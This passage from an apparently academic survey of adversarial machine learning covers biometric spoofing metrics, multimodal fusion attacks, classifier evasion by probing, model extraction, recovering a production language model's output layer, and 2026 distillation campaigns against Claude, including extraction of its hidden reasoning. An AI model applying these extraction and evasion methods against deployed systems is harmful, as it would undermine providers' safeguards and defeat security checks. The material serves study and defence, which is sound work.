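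Calculating the attack presentation classification error rate (APCER) separately for each type of attack prevents good results on one type from hiding failures on another. Suppose testers present 900 printed photographs and 100 silicone masks, and the detector catches every photograph but no masks. It misses only 10% of the attacks overall, but its APCER is 0% for photographs and 100% for masks, so an attacker who learns this will use a mask.

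The third rate matters because a fake has to pass two checks. If the detector misses 10% of the fakes of some type and the matcher would accept 60% of all fakes of that type, the whole system accepts 6%, assuming the two checks fail independently. They may not, because a carefully made fake is likely to have a better chance of passing both. If every fake that escapes the detector also satisfies the matcher, the system accepts 10%. Testing the two parts separately doesn't show how many fakes pass both.

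Genuine users also have to pass both checks. If the detector has a BPCER of 5% and the matcher rejects 3% of genuine users, almost 8% of genuine attempts fail, assuming the errors are independent. Genuine attempts usually far outnumber attacks. Among 100,000 attempts that include 100 attacks, this detector would stop about 90 attacks and reject nearly 5,000 genuine attempts. An operator who gets many complaints about these rejections will be tempted to make the detector less strict, which raises the APCER.

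None of the three rates covers injection attacks, because the standard deals with attacks at the sensor. A product can do very well on all three and still accept a video from a fake camera.

### Fakes the detector has not seen

Like any other classifier, a detector trained on examples of fake speech may learn to rely on peculiarities of the speech generators in its training data, which the next generator won't have.

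ASVspoof, a series of public challenges, tests spoofing detection for speech. The organizers release genuine and fake recordings, research teams build detectors, and the organizers score the detectors on further recordings. The first edition, in 2015, covered synthetic and converted speech, and the second, in 2017, covered replayed recordings. The third, in 2019, covered all three, with synthetic and converted speech in a logical access scenario and replays in a physical access scenario. In the logical access scenario, the fake speech reaches the verifier without passing through a loudspeaker and microphone, so it resembles an injection attack more than a presentation attack.

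The organizers' later account of the results, also called *ASVspoof 2019* (2021), concluded that the successful detectors were those that generalized to attacks absent from the training and development data. This is encouraging, but the replays in the ranked part of the challenge were computer simulations under carefully controlled acoustic conditions. The test set also included real replays, which didn't count towards the ranking.

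The fifth edition is closer to what a determined attacker would do. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado et al., 2024) describes a collection of speech from far more speakers than before, recorded in varied acoustic conditions. Outside contributors created the attacks and tested them on surrogate detectors before submitting them, to see which were likely to work. For the first time, the challenge also included adversarial attacks, which alter a signal to make a model misclassify it. One track assessed detectors alone, and the other assessed detection and speaker verification together.

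The attacks significantly compromised the organizers' baseline systems, and the competing teams' systems did substantially better. Both results are about what one would expect, since attackers who can rehearse against a similar detector will beat an ordinary one, and specialists who expect such attacks can recover much of the loss. But the challenge used a fixed set of attacks, while a bank's detector faces attackers who can adapt to it, using speech generators that have kept improving since 2024. A bank also can't judge from an improvement over a badly compromised baseline whether its own error rate is low enough.

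### One fake trait can defeat a system that checks two

One defense against spoofing is to check more than one trait, such as a face and a fingerprint. Whether an attacker then has to fake both depends on how the system combines the two scores, a step researchers call fusion.

The simplest way to combine the scores is to add them. Suppose the system accepts a total of at least 1.0. An impostor who scores 0.2 on each of two traits has a total of 0.4 and fails. If the impostor fakes one trait well enough to score 0.9, the total is 1.1 and the system accepts, even though the other trait still scores only 0.2.

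More sophisticated fusion doesn't necessarily help. The likelihood ratio rule asks how much more often a pair of scores occurs among genuine users than among impostors. If the scores are independent, the ratio is

$$f(s_1,s_2)=\frac{p(s_1\mid G)\,p(s_2\mid G)}{p(s_1\mid I)\,p(s_2\mid I)}$$

where $G$ stands for genuine users and $I$ for impostors. Suppose the fingerprint score is a thousand times as common among genuine users, and the face score is ten times as common among impostors. The ratio is 100 in favor of acceptance. The rule treats the fingerprint as overwhelming evidence because strangers' fingers almost never match so well. A latex finger does, and the rule has never seen one.

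For spoofing, Sethi and colleagues cite *Robustness of multi-modal biometric systems under realistic spoof attacks against all traits* (2011), in which Akhtar, Biggio and colleagues tested four rules for combining a face matcher with a fingerprint matcher. Earlier researchers had found that one fake trait could be enough to get an attacker in, but they had simulated the fakes by giving them the same scores as genuine users, which assumes a perfect copy. Akhtar and colleagues made actual fakes, mainly to find out whether imperfect copies of both traits would work. They reported that false acceptances could increase remarkably.

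Akhtar's thesis gives detailed figures for such systems. The fake fingerprints were the casts already described. The fake faces were printed photographs, photographs taken under much the same conditions as the real check and shown on a laptop screen, and personal photographs supplied by some users, similar to what an attacker might find online. No collection contained both the faces and fingerprints of the same people, so Akhtar paired them at random to create "virtual" users. He used 40% of these users to tune the system and the rest to test it, and averaged the results over 25 runs.

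The table shows the results for latex fingerprints and photographs on a screen. At its threshold, each rule accepted 1% of zero-effort impostors.

| Fusion rule | Genuine users rejected | Accepted with fake face only | Accepted with fake fingerprint only | Accepted with both fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 17.4% | 15.6% | 28.4% | 46.0% |
| Product | 5.2% | 1.9% | 63.2% | 66.6% |
| Weighted sum | 5.1% | 2.2% | 64.9% | 67.8% |
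| Likelihood ratio | 5.5% | 1.2% | 64.9% | 66.4% |

Under three of the four rules, a fake fingerprint alone got nearly two thirds of attackers accepted. A fake face alone achieved almost nothing, and adding one to the fake fingerprint raised the success rate by about three percentage points at most. The face matcher was considerably less accurate than the fingerprint matcher, so these rules effectively relied on the fingerprint. That made sense against honest errors and zero-effort impostors, but it also made the fingerprint the obvious trait to fake. The fourth rule, a plain sum, gave the face matcher more influence. It accepted fewer fake fingerprints but more fake faces, and it rejected more than three times as many genuine users as the other rules.

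The quality of the fakes made a large difference. At the same 1% setting, the likelihood ratio rule accepted 21.3% of the silicone fingerprints and 1.0% of the faces faked with personal photographs, so the photographs worked no better than an impostor's own face. The simulation with perfect copies would have predicted 96.8% for the fingerprints. In *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks*, Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2012) also concluded that faking one trait can be enough on systems of this type, and that assuming a perfect copy can be too pessimistic.

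Combining traits still has some value. In a further comparison using silicone fingerprints and photographs on a screen, the combined system resisted attacks on both traits better than either matcher alone resisted an attack on its one trait. But with the threshold set to reject every zero-effort impostor in the tuning data, the likelihood ratio rule still accepted 55.01% of attackers who faked both traits, compared with 0.31% of zero-effort impostors in the test data.

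### Fusion rules that allow for fakes

The minimum rule requires both scores to be high by basing the decision on the lower one. With a threshold of 0.5, it rejects the attacker with scores of 0.9 and 0.2 whom the sum rule accepted. It also rejects an account holder who scores 0.9 on the face and, because of a dry finger, 0.25 on the fingerprint. Lowering the threshold to 0.2 lets in both the account holder and the attacker.

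Biggio, Fumera and colleagues saw the same effect in experiments for their 2016 paper. They tested fake fingerprints and faces that they had not used to build their model of fake scores, and adjusted each fusion rule to reject 2% of genuine users. The minimum rule accepted 53.5% of the fake fingerprints, while the sum rule accepted 23.2%. The minimum rule accepted fewer fake faces than the sum rule (9.3% against 15.3%), but it also accepted 3.8% of impostors who faked nothing, while the sum rule accepted almost none.

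Another approach is to include fakes in the rule's model of an impostor. An earlier design, the extended likelihood ratio, does this but assumes that successful fakes score exactly like genuine traits. Its designer also has to guess how often attackers will try to spoof each matcher and how often they will succeed, because ordinary training data doesn't provide either rate. In the 2016 experiments, it accepted 49.8% of the fake fingerprints, while the plain likelihood ratio it was supposed to improve accepted 37.8%. The researchers attributed this poor result to the assumption that successful fakes score exactly like genuine traits.

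They trained two rules of their own on simulated fakes with more realistic scores. The one that did better on fingerprints accepted 17.9% of fake fingerprints, the lowest rate of any rule, but 19.1% of fake faces, the highest. To compare the rules overall, they assumed that half of all impostors fake nothing, a quarter fake a face and a quarter fake a fingerprint. The combined false acceptance rate was 9.3% for the rule that did better on fingerprints, 8.8% for their other rule, and 7.1% for plain multiplication of the scores, which needs no training. The rates varied widely between runs, so the ranking of the three is uncertain. The researchers plausibly argue that trained rules should cope with a wider variety of conditions than multiplication, but this experiment doesn't demonstrate it.

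A system can also check the traits in series, requesting a second only if the first is inconclusive. *Evaluation of serial and parallel multibiometric system under spoofing attacks* found that this could offer a good compromise between accuracy, speed and robustness. One fake trait could still defeat the system, since a convincing fake of the first may mean that it never requests the second.

These percentages come from artifacts and matchers that are more than ten years old, and they don't predict how a current product would perform. The tests also favored the attacker in some ways, since the owners of the fingers cooperated and the fusion rules were used without a liveness detector. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues regard better fusion as a complement to liveness detection. If each sensor has a good detector, the attacker needs an artifact that passes at least one of them. If the system then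 rejects anyone who fails the matcher or the detector for any trait, the attacker has to fake every trait, but the system will also reject every genuine user with one bad reading.

### Forged senders can deny service

Spoofing can give an attacker access, and it can also cause trouble for the person whose identity the attacker uses.

The sender of an email writes the "From" line and can enter someone else's address. Barreno and colleagues describe an attack in which a spammer forges the victim's address as the sender, so that bounces and replies to the spam flood the victim's inbox. The victim may still receive every legitimate message but can no longer find them.

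Barreno and colleagues note that some filters block many of the bounced messages. The spammer must then send enough messages to overwhelm the victim with vacation replies and angry letters alone. Because each victim requires many messages with the same forged address, the attack suits a few chosen targets better than a whole population. Receiving servers can also check whether the domain in the "From" line authorized the message. If they discard the forgeries without replying, those messages produce no replies to flood the victim.

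A second example from Barreno and colleagues does use a classifier, which detects intrusions and blocks the machines they come from. The attacker sends obvious intrusions that appear to come from a legitimate machine, and the system cuts that machine off. The classifier labels the traffic correctly, but the system relies on a source address that the attacker forged. Barreno and colleagues present this scenario as hypothetical. In practice, replies to a forged address go to its real owner, so the attacker can't easily carry on a two-way connection. The intrusion therefore has to be recognizable from traffic that needs no reply.

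The toy login system could have the same weakness. If it locks an account after five failed voice checks, anyone who knows the account name can lock out the owner by claiming to be the owner and speaking in a different voice five times. The attacker doesn't need a recording, and a better matcher or liveness detector would only make the lockout more reliable. The system could limit attempts from each device instead of locking the account, but an attacker with many devices could then keep guessing for longer.

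## Reverse engineering attacks learn the model from its answers

When stage two of the toy login system rejects a stranger's voice, the stranger learns that the voice isn't close enough. An attacker learns very little from one rejection, but may be able to reverse-engineer stage two's rule from the results of several hundred attempts. Some attackers do this without wanting to log in.

### What the attacker wants to learn

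Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, studied cloud services that trained models for their customers and charged for predictions. A user of such a service might want a working copy of somebody's model, to avoid paying for further predictions. A spammer might only want to know enough about a filter to evade it later. Others want to know what kind of model they are dealing with or which features it uses. Tramèr and colleagues worked out the type of model behind Amazon's service, for example, which Amazon had documented only in part. (A copy can also leak private training data.)

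Knowing the exact parameters would help with all of these aims, but few attackers need them. For example, doubling all of a filter's weights and its threshold doesn't change the labels it gives.

In *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, Jagielski and colleagues (2019) distinguish a copy's accuracy, the share of inputs it labels correctly, from its fidelity, the share on which it agrees with the target, mistakes included. They associate accuracy with theft and fidelity with reconnaissance for another attack.

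Suppose a spam filter labels 900 of 1,000 messages correctly, and an attacker's copy corrects 60 of its errors but makes 10 new ones. The copy is 95% accurate, which is better than the original, but its fidelity, the share of messages it labels the same way as the original, is only 93%. The copy would suit someone who wants a free spam filter, but it is less useful to a spammer looking for spam that the real filter lets through, because the 60 corrected errors may include such messages.

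Fidelity also depends on the inputs used to measure it. Tramèr and colleagues measured it on data like the training data and on random points from the whole feature space. A copy can match the original model well on ordinary inputs but poorly on unusual ones, which an evasion attack may well use.

The hardest goal is functionally equivalent extraction, which means making a copy that gives the same output as the target for every input. Training a model on the target's answers doesn't generally achieve this. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a case in which the attacker's best copy reached a fidelity of only 93.4%, even with all the training data and settings. Jagielski and colleagues explain that training involves some randomness, including in how the graphics processors behave, so two runs don't produce identical models.

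They also tried calculating the parameters directly. The resulting network agreed with its target on every test sample, but scaling this method up remained an open problem. The training approach worked on a model with several million parameters that had learned from a billion images.

### Finding the cheapest change

The spammer whom Lowd and Meek consider has no use for a copy, only for the cheapest version of the ideal message that the filter will accept. For any kind of input, the cost of an altered version $x$ is

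$$a(x)=\sum_i a_i\,|x_i-x_i^a|$$

where $x^a$ is the ideal input and $a_i$ is the cost of changing feature $i$ by one unit. At the start, the attacker has one input that the classifier labels malicious and one that it labels legitimate. They know the features, can send any combination of values, and see only the label.

For example, stage one of the toy login system passes visitors whose click time and irregularity add up to at least 1. The attacker doesn't know this rule, but has the script, which scores 0.1 on both features and fails, and a recording of the real visitor, who scores 0.7 on click time and 0.5 on irregularity and passes. Slower clicks would delay the script's work, so the attacker assigns a penalty of 3 per unit to click time and 1 per unit to irregularity.

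1. **Find a sign witness.** The attacker starts with the script's values and replaces them with the real visitor's, one feature at a time. With click time at 0.7, the script still fails. With irregularity at 0.5 as well, it passes. The inputs (0.7, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.5) differ in one feature and get different labels. Lowd and Meek call such a pair a sign witness because it shows the sign of that feature's weight: here, more irregularity makes a visitor look more human.
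2. **Find the boundary.** The attacker tries a value halfway between 0.1 and 0.5, then halves whichever interval contains the change of label, and so on. This line search closes in on an irregularity of 0.3.
3. **Compare the other weights.** The attacker moves back a known distance from the boundary, to (0.7, 0.1), and searches along click time until the label changes, which happens at 0.9. An extra 0.2 of click time makes up for 0.2 less irregularity, so the two weights are equal. (Lowd and Meek move back a whole unit, but the toy scale is too short for that.)
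4. **Change the best feature.** Irregularity has the same weight as click time at a third of the cost. Starting from the original script, a last line search shows that irregularity has to rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

The disguised script clicks as fast as before but moves the pointer very irregularly, at a cost of 0.8. Slowing the clicks instead would have cost 2.4. A linear classifier adds up the contributions of its features, so the attacker can minimize the cost by changing only the feature with the most weight per unit of cost. Real features have limits, though. If irregularity couldn't go above 0.8, the attacker would also have to slow the clicks a little.

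A line search needs few probes, since ten halvings reduce an interval to about a thousandth of its length. Lowd and Meek proved that this method can get arbitrarily close to the minimum cost for any linear classifier with continuous features. The number of probes grows only polynomially with the number of features and the length of the numbers involved.

### When features are words

A line search needs features that vary continuously, so an attacker can't run one on a filter whose features are the presence or absence of words. Lowd and Meek proved that even deciding whether a word has a sign witness, a pair of messages that differ only in that word and are classified differently, is NP-complete. A word with a tiny weight changes the classification only if the message's score is already within that weight of the threshold. Building such a message is like choosing numbers from a list to reach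 an exact total, which is also NP-complete.

But a spammer can evade the filter without knowing every word's sign. For the case where every added or removed word costs the same, Lowd and Meek start with the legitimate message and treat it as the ideal spam plus a long list of changes. Their algorithm drops any change that the message doesn't need to get through, then looks for two changes that one new change can replace. It stops when neither step can shorten the list further.

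The result has at most twice as many changes as the best possible disguise. If a disguise existed with fewer than half as many changes as the current message, its most useful change would have to do more than the current message's two least useful changes combined. The algorithm would already have replaced those two changes with that one.

Lowd and Meek tested an optimized version on the two Hotmail filters described earlier, 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. They simulated a spammer who sends messages to a test account and sees which ones the filter blocks.

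| Words available | Filter | Median words changed | Median probes | Most probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Naive Bayes | 23 | 261,000 | 6,472,000 |
| 23,000 from a dictionary | Maximum entropy | 10 | 119,000 | 646,000 |
| 1,000 most common | Naive Bayes | 34 | 25,000 | 656,000 |
| 1,000 most common | Maximum entropy | 12 | 10,000 | 95,000 |
| 1,000 at random | Naive Bayes | 31 | 23,000 | 755,000 |
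| 1,000 at random | Maximum entropy | 12 | 9,000 | 78,000 |

More than half of the disguises were within 17% of the optimal cost, and the worst was 50% above it. These figures exclude the 16.3% of runs against naive Bayes and the 27.6% of runs against maximum entropy in which the attacker never found a first sign witness. Lowd and Meek thought that a real spammer could usually find one by changing the subject line or starting from a different pair of messages.

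A defender could limit the number of probes. If a mail service let each account receive 500 test messages a day, the attack in the table that needs the fewest probes would take 18 days to disguise one email. But a spammer with 50 accounts could finish in a morning, and another algorithm might need fewer probes, since Lowd and Meek designed theirs to be easy to analyze and did not try to minimize them. The defender could also look for a long series of nearly identical messages whose classification keeps switching between spam and legitimate, which is unusual in normal mail. Or the defender could retrain the filter before the search ends, though Lowd and Meek left open how well their attack would do against a filter that keeps changing.

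Their guarantee also depends on the kind of classifier. A contrived filter might accept only two messages in the world, and a spammer who knows the more expensive one can find the other only by luck or an exhaustive search. (Later work on near-optimal evasion covers some classifiers with curved boundaries.)

### Solving for the parameters

An attacker who sees probabilities as well as labels can often skip the searching. A logistic regression model, one of the most common classifiers, adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability:

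$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}}\qquad\text{so}\qquad \log\frac{p}{1-p}=w\cdot x+\beta$$

Here $w$ is the list of weights and $\beta$ is a constant called the intercept. The left side of the second equation is the log-odds, which the attacker can calculate from the returned probability. Each probe then gives one linear equation in the unknown parameters. A model with $d$ features has $d+1$ unknowns, so $d+1$ suitable probes are enough to find them.

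Take a model with weights 2 and −1 and an intercept of 0.5, none of which the attacker knows:

| Probe | Probability returned | Log-odds | What it equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | $\beta$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | $w_1+\beta$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | $w_2+\beta$ |

The first row gives the intercept, and subtracting the intercept from each of the other two rows gives the weights. The attacker has recovered the whole model with three probes, apart from rounding.

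Tramèr and colleagues reverse engineered logistic regression models that they had trained on a range of datasets. They needed 41 probes on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. At the prices Google then charged, an attack would have cost less than ten cents. The number of probes doesn't depend on how much data went into the model, so a user could copy in seconds a model whose training data took years to collect.

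They also attacked real services, targeting models trained in their own accounts. On Amazon's service, they extracted a handwritten-digit classifier with 650 probes in 70 seconds.

Neural networks lead to equations that can't be solved directly, so the attacker has to fit a copy step by step. For one small network with 2,225 parameters, a copy fitted with 1,112 probes agreed with the original on 98.2% of the test data but only 94.3% of random points. With 11,125 probes, the copy agreed on more than 99.9% of both.

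Decision trees need a different approach because their output doesn't vary smoothly with the input. A tree tests the features in sequence, and every input that reaches the same endpoint gets the same confidence value. Tramèr and colleagues used that value to identify the endpoint. They changed one feature at a time and watched for the value to change, to find where the tree splits the inputs. On the BigML service, they recovered one tree with 1,150 probes and another with 4,013.

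Probe limits do little to stop equation solving, since any limit low enough to prevent 41 probes would make the service useless to most customers. The attack is also hard to detect. In the logistic and neural network attacks, no probe depends on an earlier answer, so the attacker can choose random inputs and send them all in one batch.

### Giving less away in each answer

The obvious defense is to make the answers less precise. If the service in the example rounded its probabilities to one decimal place, it would return 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4. Solving the same equations would then give weights of about 1.79 and −0.81 and an intercept of 0.41. These values are noticeably off, but the decision boundary barely moves. When $x_2=1$, the boundary is at $x_1=0.25$ in the true model and at about 0.23 in the copy. An attacker who wants better figures can send more probes and average out the rounding errors.

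An attacker needs more probes when the model returns only labels. If the model returns yes whenever the probability is at least one half, the three probes return yes, yes and no. Countless models would return those same labels, so the attacker has to use line searches instead. The label changes at $x_2=0.5$ when $x_1$ is fixed at 0, and at $x_1=0.25$ when $x_2$ is fixed at 1. These two points determine the boundary, which gives the ratios between the three parameters. At ten probes per search, the attacker uses about twenty probes instead of three.

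The attacker can't learn the scale of the parameters from the labels, because weights of 4 and −2 with an intercept of 1 would produce the same labels. A user who wanted a copy that returns good probabilities would need the scale, but a spammer needs only the boundary to evade detection.

Tramèr and colleagues tested this defense on larger models, partly by extending Lowd and Meek's algorithm. Using only labels, they extracted copies that agreed with the targets on more than 99% of the input space for several types of model, but they needed up to 100 times as many probes as equation solving. So the defense makes extraction harder but doesn't prevent it. The models they tested were small by current standards. Since 2024, cryptographers have also recovered the parameters of some neural networks from labels alone, by following the bends in the decision boundary.

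### Letting a surrogate choose the next probe

Because each answer contains so little information, the attacker's choice of questions matters. Active learning is a family of methods for choosing them, usually used to save human effort. When doctors have to label X-rays by hand, for example, a program picks the X-rays whose labels would improve it most. An attacker can use the same methods, with the target model supplying the labels instead of doctors.

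A common version works in rounds. The attacker trains a surrogate model on the target's answers so far, finds the inputs the surrogate is least certain about, sends them to the target, and retrains the surrogate on the results. These inputs lie near the surrogate's decision boundary, so each round corrects the boundary where it is most uncertain.

With one feature and one threshold, this is the same as a line search. Ten well-chosen probes locate the threshold to within a thousandth, while random probing would take around two thousand. The advantage is usually smaller with many features and a complicated boundary. A surrogate's predictions can also be confident but wrong in a region the attacker has never probed, and an attacker who relies on the surrogate to choose probes will then never probe there. Mixing in some random probes reduces this risk.

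Lowd and Meek distinguish their problem from active learning. An active learner tries to learn the whole decision boundary accurately for naturally occurring inputs, while their attacker needs only one point across the boundary that is close to the input the attacker would ideally use.

Careful probing may be easier to notice because ordinary users seldom send a stream of inputs that are hard to classify. A defender could watch for accounts whose inputs cluster around the model's decision boundary. An attacker can hide these probes among ordinary inputs, but that adds queries, which active learning was meant to reduce.

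### Answers that vary at random

All these searches depend on the target giving the same answer to the same input. In *Adding Robustness to Support Vector Machines Against Adversarial Reverse Engineering*, Alabdulmohsin, Gao and Zhang (2014) propose making the answers vary. A support vector machine is a classifier that puts its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training examples on either side. The defender learns a distribution of such classifiers instead of just one, and picks a classifier from it at random. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues argue that a defender can almost always add a lot of variation this way without losing accuracy.

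The toy login system shows how this is possible. Suppose stage one picks a new threshold for each visit, with equal chances of 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. A real person with a total of 1.05, who always passed before, now fails one time in three. A real person with a total of 0.95, who always failed, now passes one time in three. If the two groups are about the same size, the overall false positive rate stays about the same. But people near the threshold get different results on different days for no reason they can see. Bots near the threshold also get varying results, and some will now get in.

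The attacker's line search suffers more, because one misleading answer sends it into the wrong half of the interval and it never comes back. The attacker can repeat each probe and take the majority answer, but this multiplies the number of probes. Repetition also lets the attacker use the pass rate as a rough confidence score, since a script that passes on two thirds of its visits must have a total between 1.0 and 1.1. A fixed classifier that returned only labels would not reveal this.

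The defender can prevent this by choosing one classifier at random each day, but the attacker then has all day to search a fixed target. An attacker who only wants to get in can aim for a total of 1.1, which passes whichever threshold is in use. Random answers therefore hinder an attacker who wants the exact boundary more than one who is willing to overshoot it.

### One layer of a production language model

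Equation solving has a descendant that works on parts of large language models. These models produce text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. In the last step, the model multiplies a list of internal numbers by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary:

$$z=W\,g(x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $g(x)$ is the list of $h$ internal numbers, and $W$ is the matrix, with one row per token. The number $h$ is called the hidden dimension.

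The vocabulary is usually much larger than $h$, which lets an attacker work out $h$ from the model's scores. For example, a model with two internal numbers and a three-token vocabulary answers each prompt with three scores, which form a point in three-dimensional space. The scores come from only two numbers, so all the points lie on one plane. An attacker who collects the scores for many prompts can see this and conclude that $h=2$.

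The position of the plane also partly reveals $W$. For any invertible matrix $S$, replacing $W$ with $WS$ and $g(x)$ with $S^{-1}g(x)$ produces the same scores, so an attacker can't tell the two versions apart with any number of probes.

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered this matrix, up to such symmetries, for two OpenAI models, ada and babbage. They spent less than $20 on queries and found hidden dimensions of 1,024 and 2,048. For the larger gpt-3.5-turbo, they recovered the hidden dimension and estimated that recovering the whole matrix would cost under $2,000.

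They describe this as the first attack to extract precise, nontrivial information of this kind from production language models. It doesn't produce a working copy, because the part of the model that computes $g(x)$, which is nearly all of it, remains unknown. The attack also depends on information about the scores, so a service can make it harder by revealing less about them, but this makes the scores less useful to customers who need them for their own purposes.

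### Distillation of large models

A company that wants its own model to write code as well as a competitor's can train it on the competitor's answers, whereas one layer of the competitor's parameters would be of little use. In this technique, called distillation, a "student" model learns from the outputs of a stronger "teacher". AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller and cheaper ones.

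In the terms Jagielski and colleagues use, distillation mostly aims for accuracy. The student should solve the problems that the teacher can solve, but it can word its answers differently. Whoever trains the student may learn nothing about how the teacher works. Distillation is reverse engineering only in the loose sense that model extraction includes any copy of what a model can do.

In 2026, American AI companies made a series of accusations about distillation. OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives on February 12 that the Chinese company DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on its work, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16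 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories and gave these counts for five of them:

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July |
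| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |

The table can't serve as a ranking because the periods differ too much. The numbers come from Anthropic, and outsiders can't repeat the count without its records. The company says it identified the laboratories with high confidence from network addresses, technical data attached to the requests and, in some cases, reports from other companies that had seen the same activity.

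The US government has made similar accusations. In April, White House official Michael Kratsios said that such campaigns let foreign companies release models that appear to match American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On September 8, three US agencies alleged in a joint advisory that six Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). Five of the six are also on Anthropic's list. This somewhat supports Anthropic's account, but it may not be independent, since Anthropic shares its evidence with the authorities.

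EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) quotes China's Ministry of Commerce calling the American claims "groundless and legally unsound". Computer Weekly adds that the accusers are themselves widely accused of training on other people's data without permission. That is a fair point about their standing to complain, but it is irrelevant to whether the campaigns took place.

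How much the accused companies gained is harder to establish than whether they sent the requests. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation brought significant improvements with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. But an exchange isn't necessarily a training example. Anthropic says most of the exchanges it attributed to Zhipu over one ten-day period were used to clean up material Zhipu had already collected. EconoTimes notes that the disclosures don't quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole.

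The campaigns suggest that the usual limits on each account are a weak defense at this scale. Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is fewer than 700 per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily reach. Banning accounts, another usual defense, helps only for a while. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool.

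Detection has to work across accounts, because a single request may look normal. Anthropic looks for thousands of variations on one prompt, aimed at one narrow skill and coming from hundreds of coordinated accounts. It says it caught the MiniMax campaign this way before MiniMax released the model it was training. Proxy services respond by mixing these prompts with requests from unrelated customers.

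Anthropic also withholds the full text of the reasoning that Claude produces before it replies, because that text is especially valuable for training. Anthropic conceded in its September report that several laboratories found ways to extract the reasoning anyway. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic claimed in October that newer safeguards cut the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%, while blocking fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests. These are the company's own early results, and the laboratories have had little time to adapt.

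These measures do little about conversations that someone else has already had with the model. Anthropic says some laboratories buy saved exchanges from resellers, including proxy operators who record their customers' conversations without telling them. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this route much harder to close than direct attacks. The buyer never queries the model, and the saved requests may have come from ordinary users, so there may be no unusual probing to detect.

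## How reverse engineering supports evasion

A spammer with a rough copy of a filter can test messages on it as often as they like without the mail service seeing those tests. Only the probes used to make the copy have to go through the real filter. But copying isn't always worth the effort, because an attacker may need only the inputs that got through during probing.

Sethi and Kantardzic compared the two approaches using a framework they call Seed-Explore-Exploit. In the seed phase, the attacker finds at least one input that the target accepts. A spammer could use a legitimate email from their own inbox. In the explore phase, the attacker sends a limited number of probes to find out what else the target accepts. In the exploit phase, the attacker uses the results to generate the real attack and gets no further feedback from the target.

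### Working outward from accepted inputs

The Anchor Points attack starts with one accepted input. The attacker changes all its features at random and sends the result as a probe. If the target accepts it, it becomes an anchor point, and later probes can start from it too. The typical size of the change depends on how well the search is going:

$$R_i=(R_{\max}-R_{\min})\frac{a_i}{i}+R_{\min}$$

Here $i$ is the number of the current probe and $a_i$ is the number of probes accepted so far. Sethi and Kantardzic set $R_{\min}$ to 0.1 and $R_{\max}$ to 0.5. If the target has accepted about half of the probes, the next change has a typical size of 0.3 on each feature. If it has accepted nine tenths, the size rises to 0.46. The search therefore moves further when more of its probes have been accepted.

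To produce an attack sample, the attacker picks two anchor points, changes each one slightly at random, and chooses a random point on the straight line between them. In stage one of the toy login system, (0.7, 0.5) and (0.4, 0.8) both pass. The point halfway between them, (0.55, 0.65), totals 1.2 and also passes. Ignoring the slight random changes, any such blend passes stage one, because a straight line between two points on the same side of a flat boundary stays on that side. If the accepted region has a dent or a hole, a blend of two accepted inputs can fail.

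### Probing near the boundary

In the Reverse Engineering attack, the attacker starts with one accepted input and one rejected input. The decision boundary must lie between them, so the attacker probes near the midpoint. Probing only along the line between the two inputs would reveal just one small part of the boundary. The attacker therefore moves a random distance from the midpoint, at a right angle to that line.

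The real visitor at (0.7, 0.5) passes stage one, and the script at (0.1, 0.1) fails. The attacker starts at their midpoint, (0.4, 0.3), and steps sideways by about 0.18 to probe (0.3, 0.45), which totals 0.75 and fails. The attacker then pairs this probe with the real visitor, starts at their midpoint, (0.5, 0.475), and takes a smaller sideways step to (0.49, 0.555), which totals 1.045 and passes. After two probes, the attacker has an accepted input and a rejected one that are much closer together than the original pair, and neither is on the original line.

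When the probe budget runs out, the attacker trains a surrogate on all the probes and the target's responses. Sethi and Kantardzic used a linear support vector machine. The attacker then repeats the Anchor Points search, probing the surrogate instead of the target. These probes don't count against the budget, so the attacker can make much larger random changes and discard any sample that the surrogate rejects.

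Sethi and Kantardzic recommend Anchor Points to an attacker in a hurry, such as one who has found a weakness and expects the defender to fix it soon. Reverse engineering suits a patient attacker who can send more probes.

### Results against a linear target

Sethi and colleagues tested both attacks on ten datasets. Three came from security: Spambase (spam), KDD99 (network intrusions) and CAPTCHA (telling people from bots by their mouse movements). The other seven were ordinary classification problems, such as telling the digit 0 from the digit 8, with one class treated as malicious. In each run, the attacker sent 1,000 probes and then generated 2,000 attack samples. They averaged the results over 30 runs and measured success by the effective attack rate, the share of attack samples that the target labels legitimate.

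The first target was a support vector machine with a flat boundary, the same type of model as the surrogate. Across the ten datasets, the mean effective attack rate was 97.7% for Anchor Points and 91.2% for Reverse Engineering. The table gives the results for seven of the datasets.

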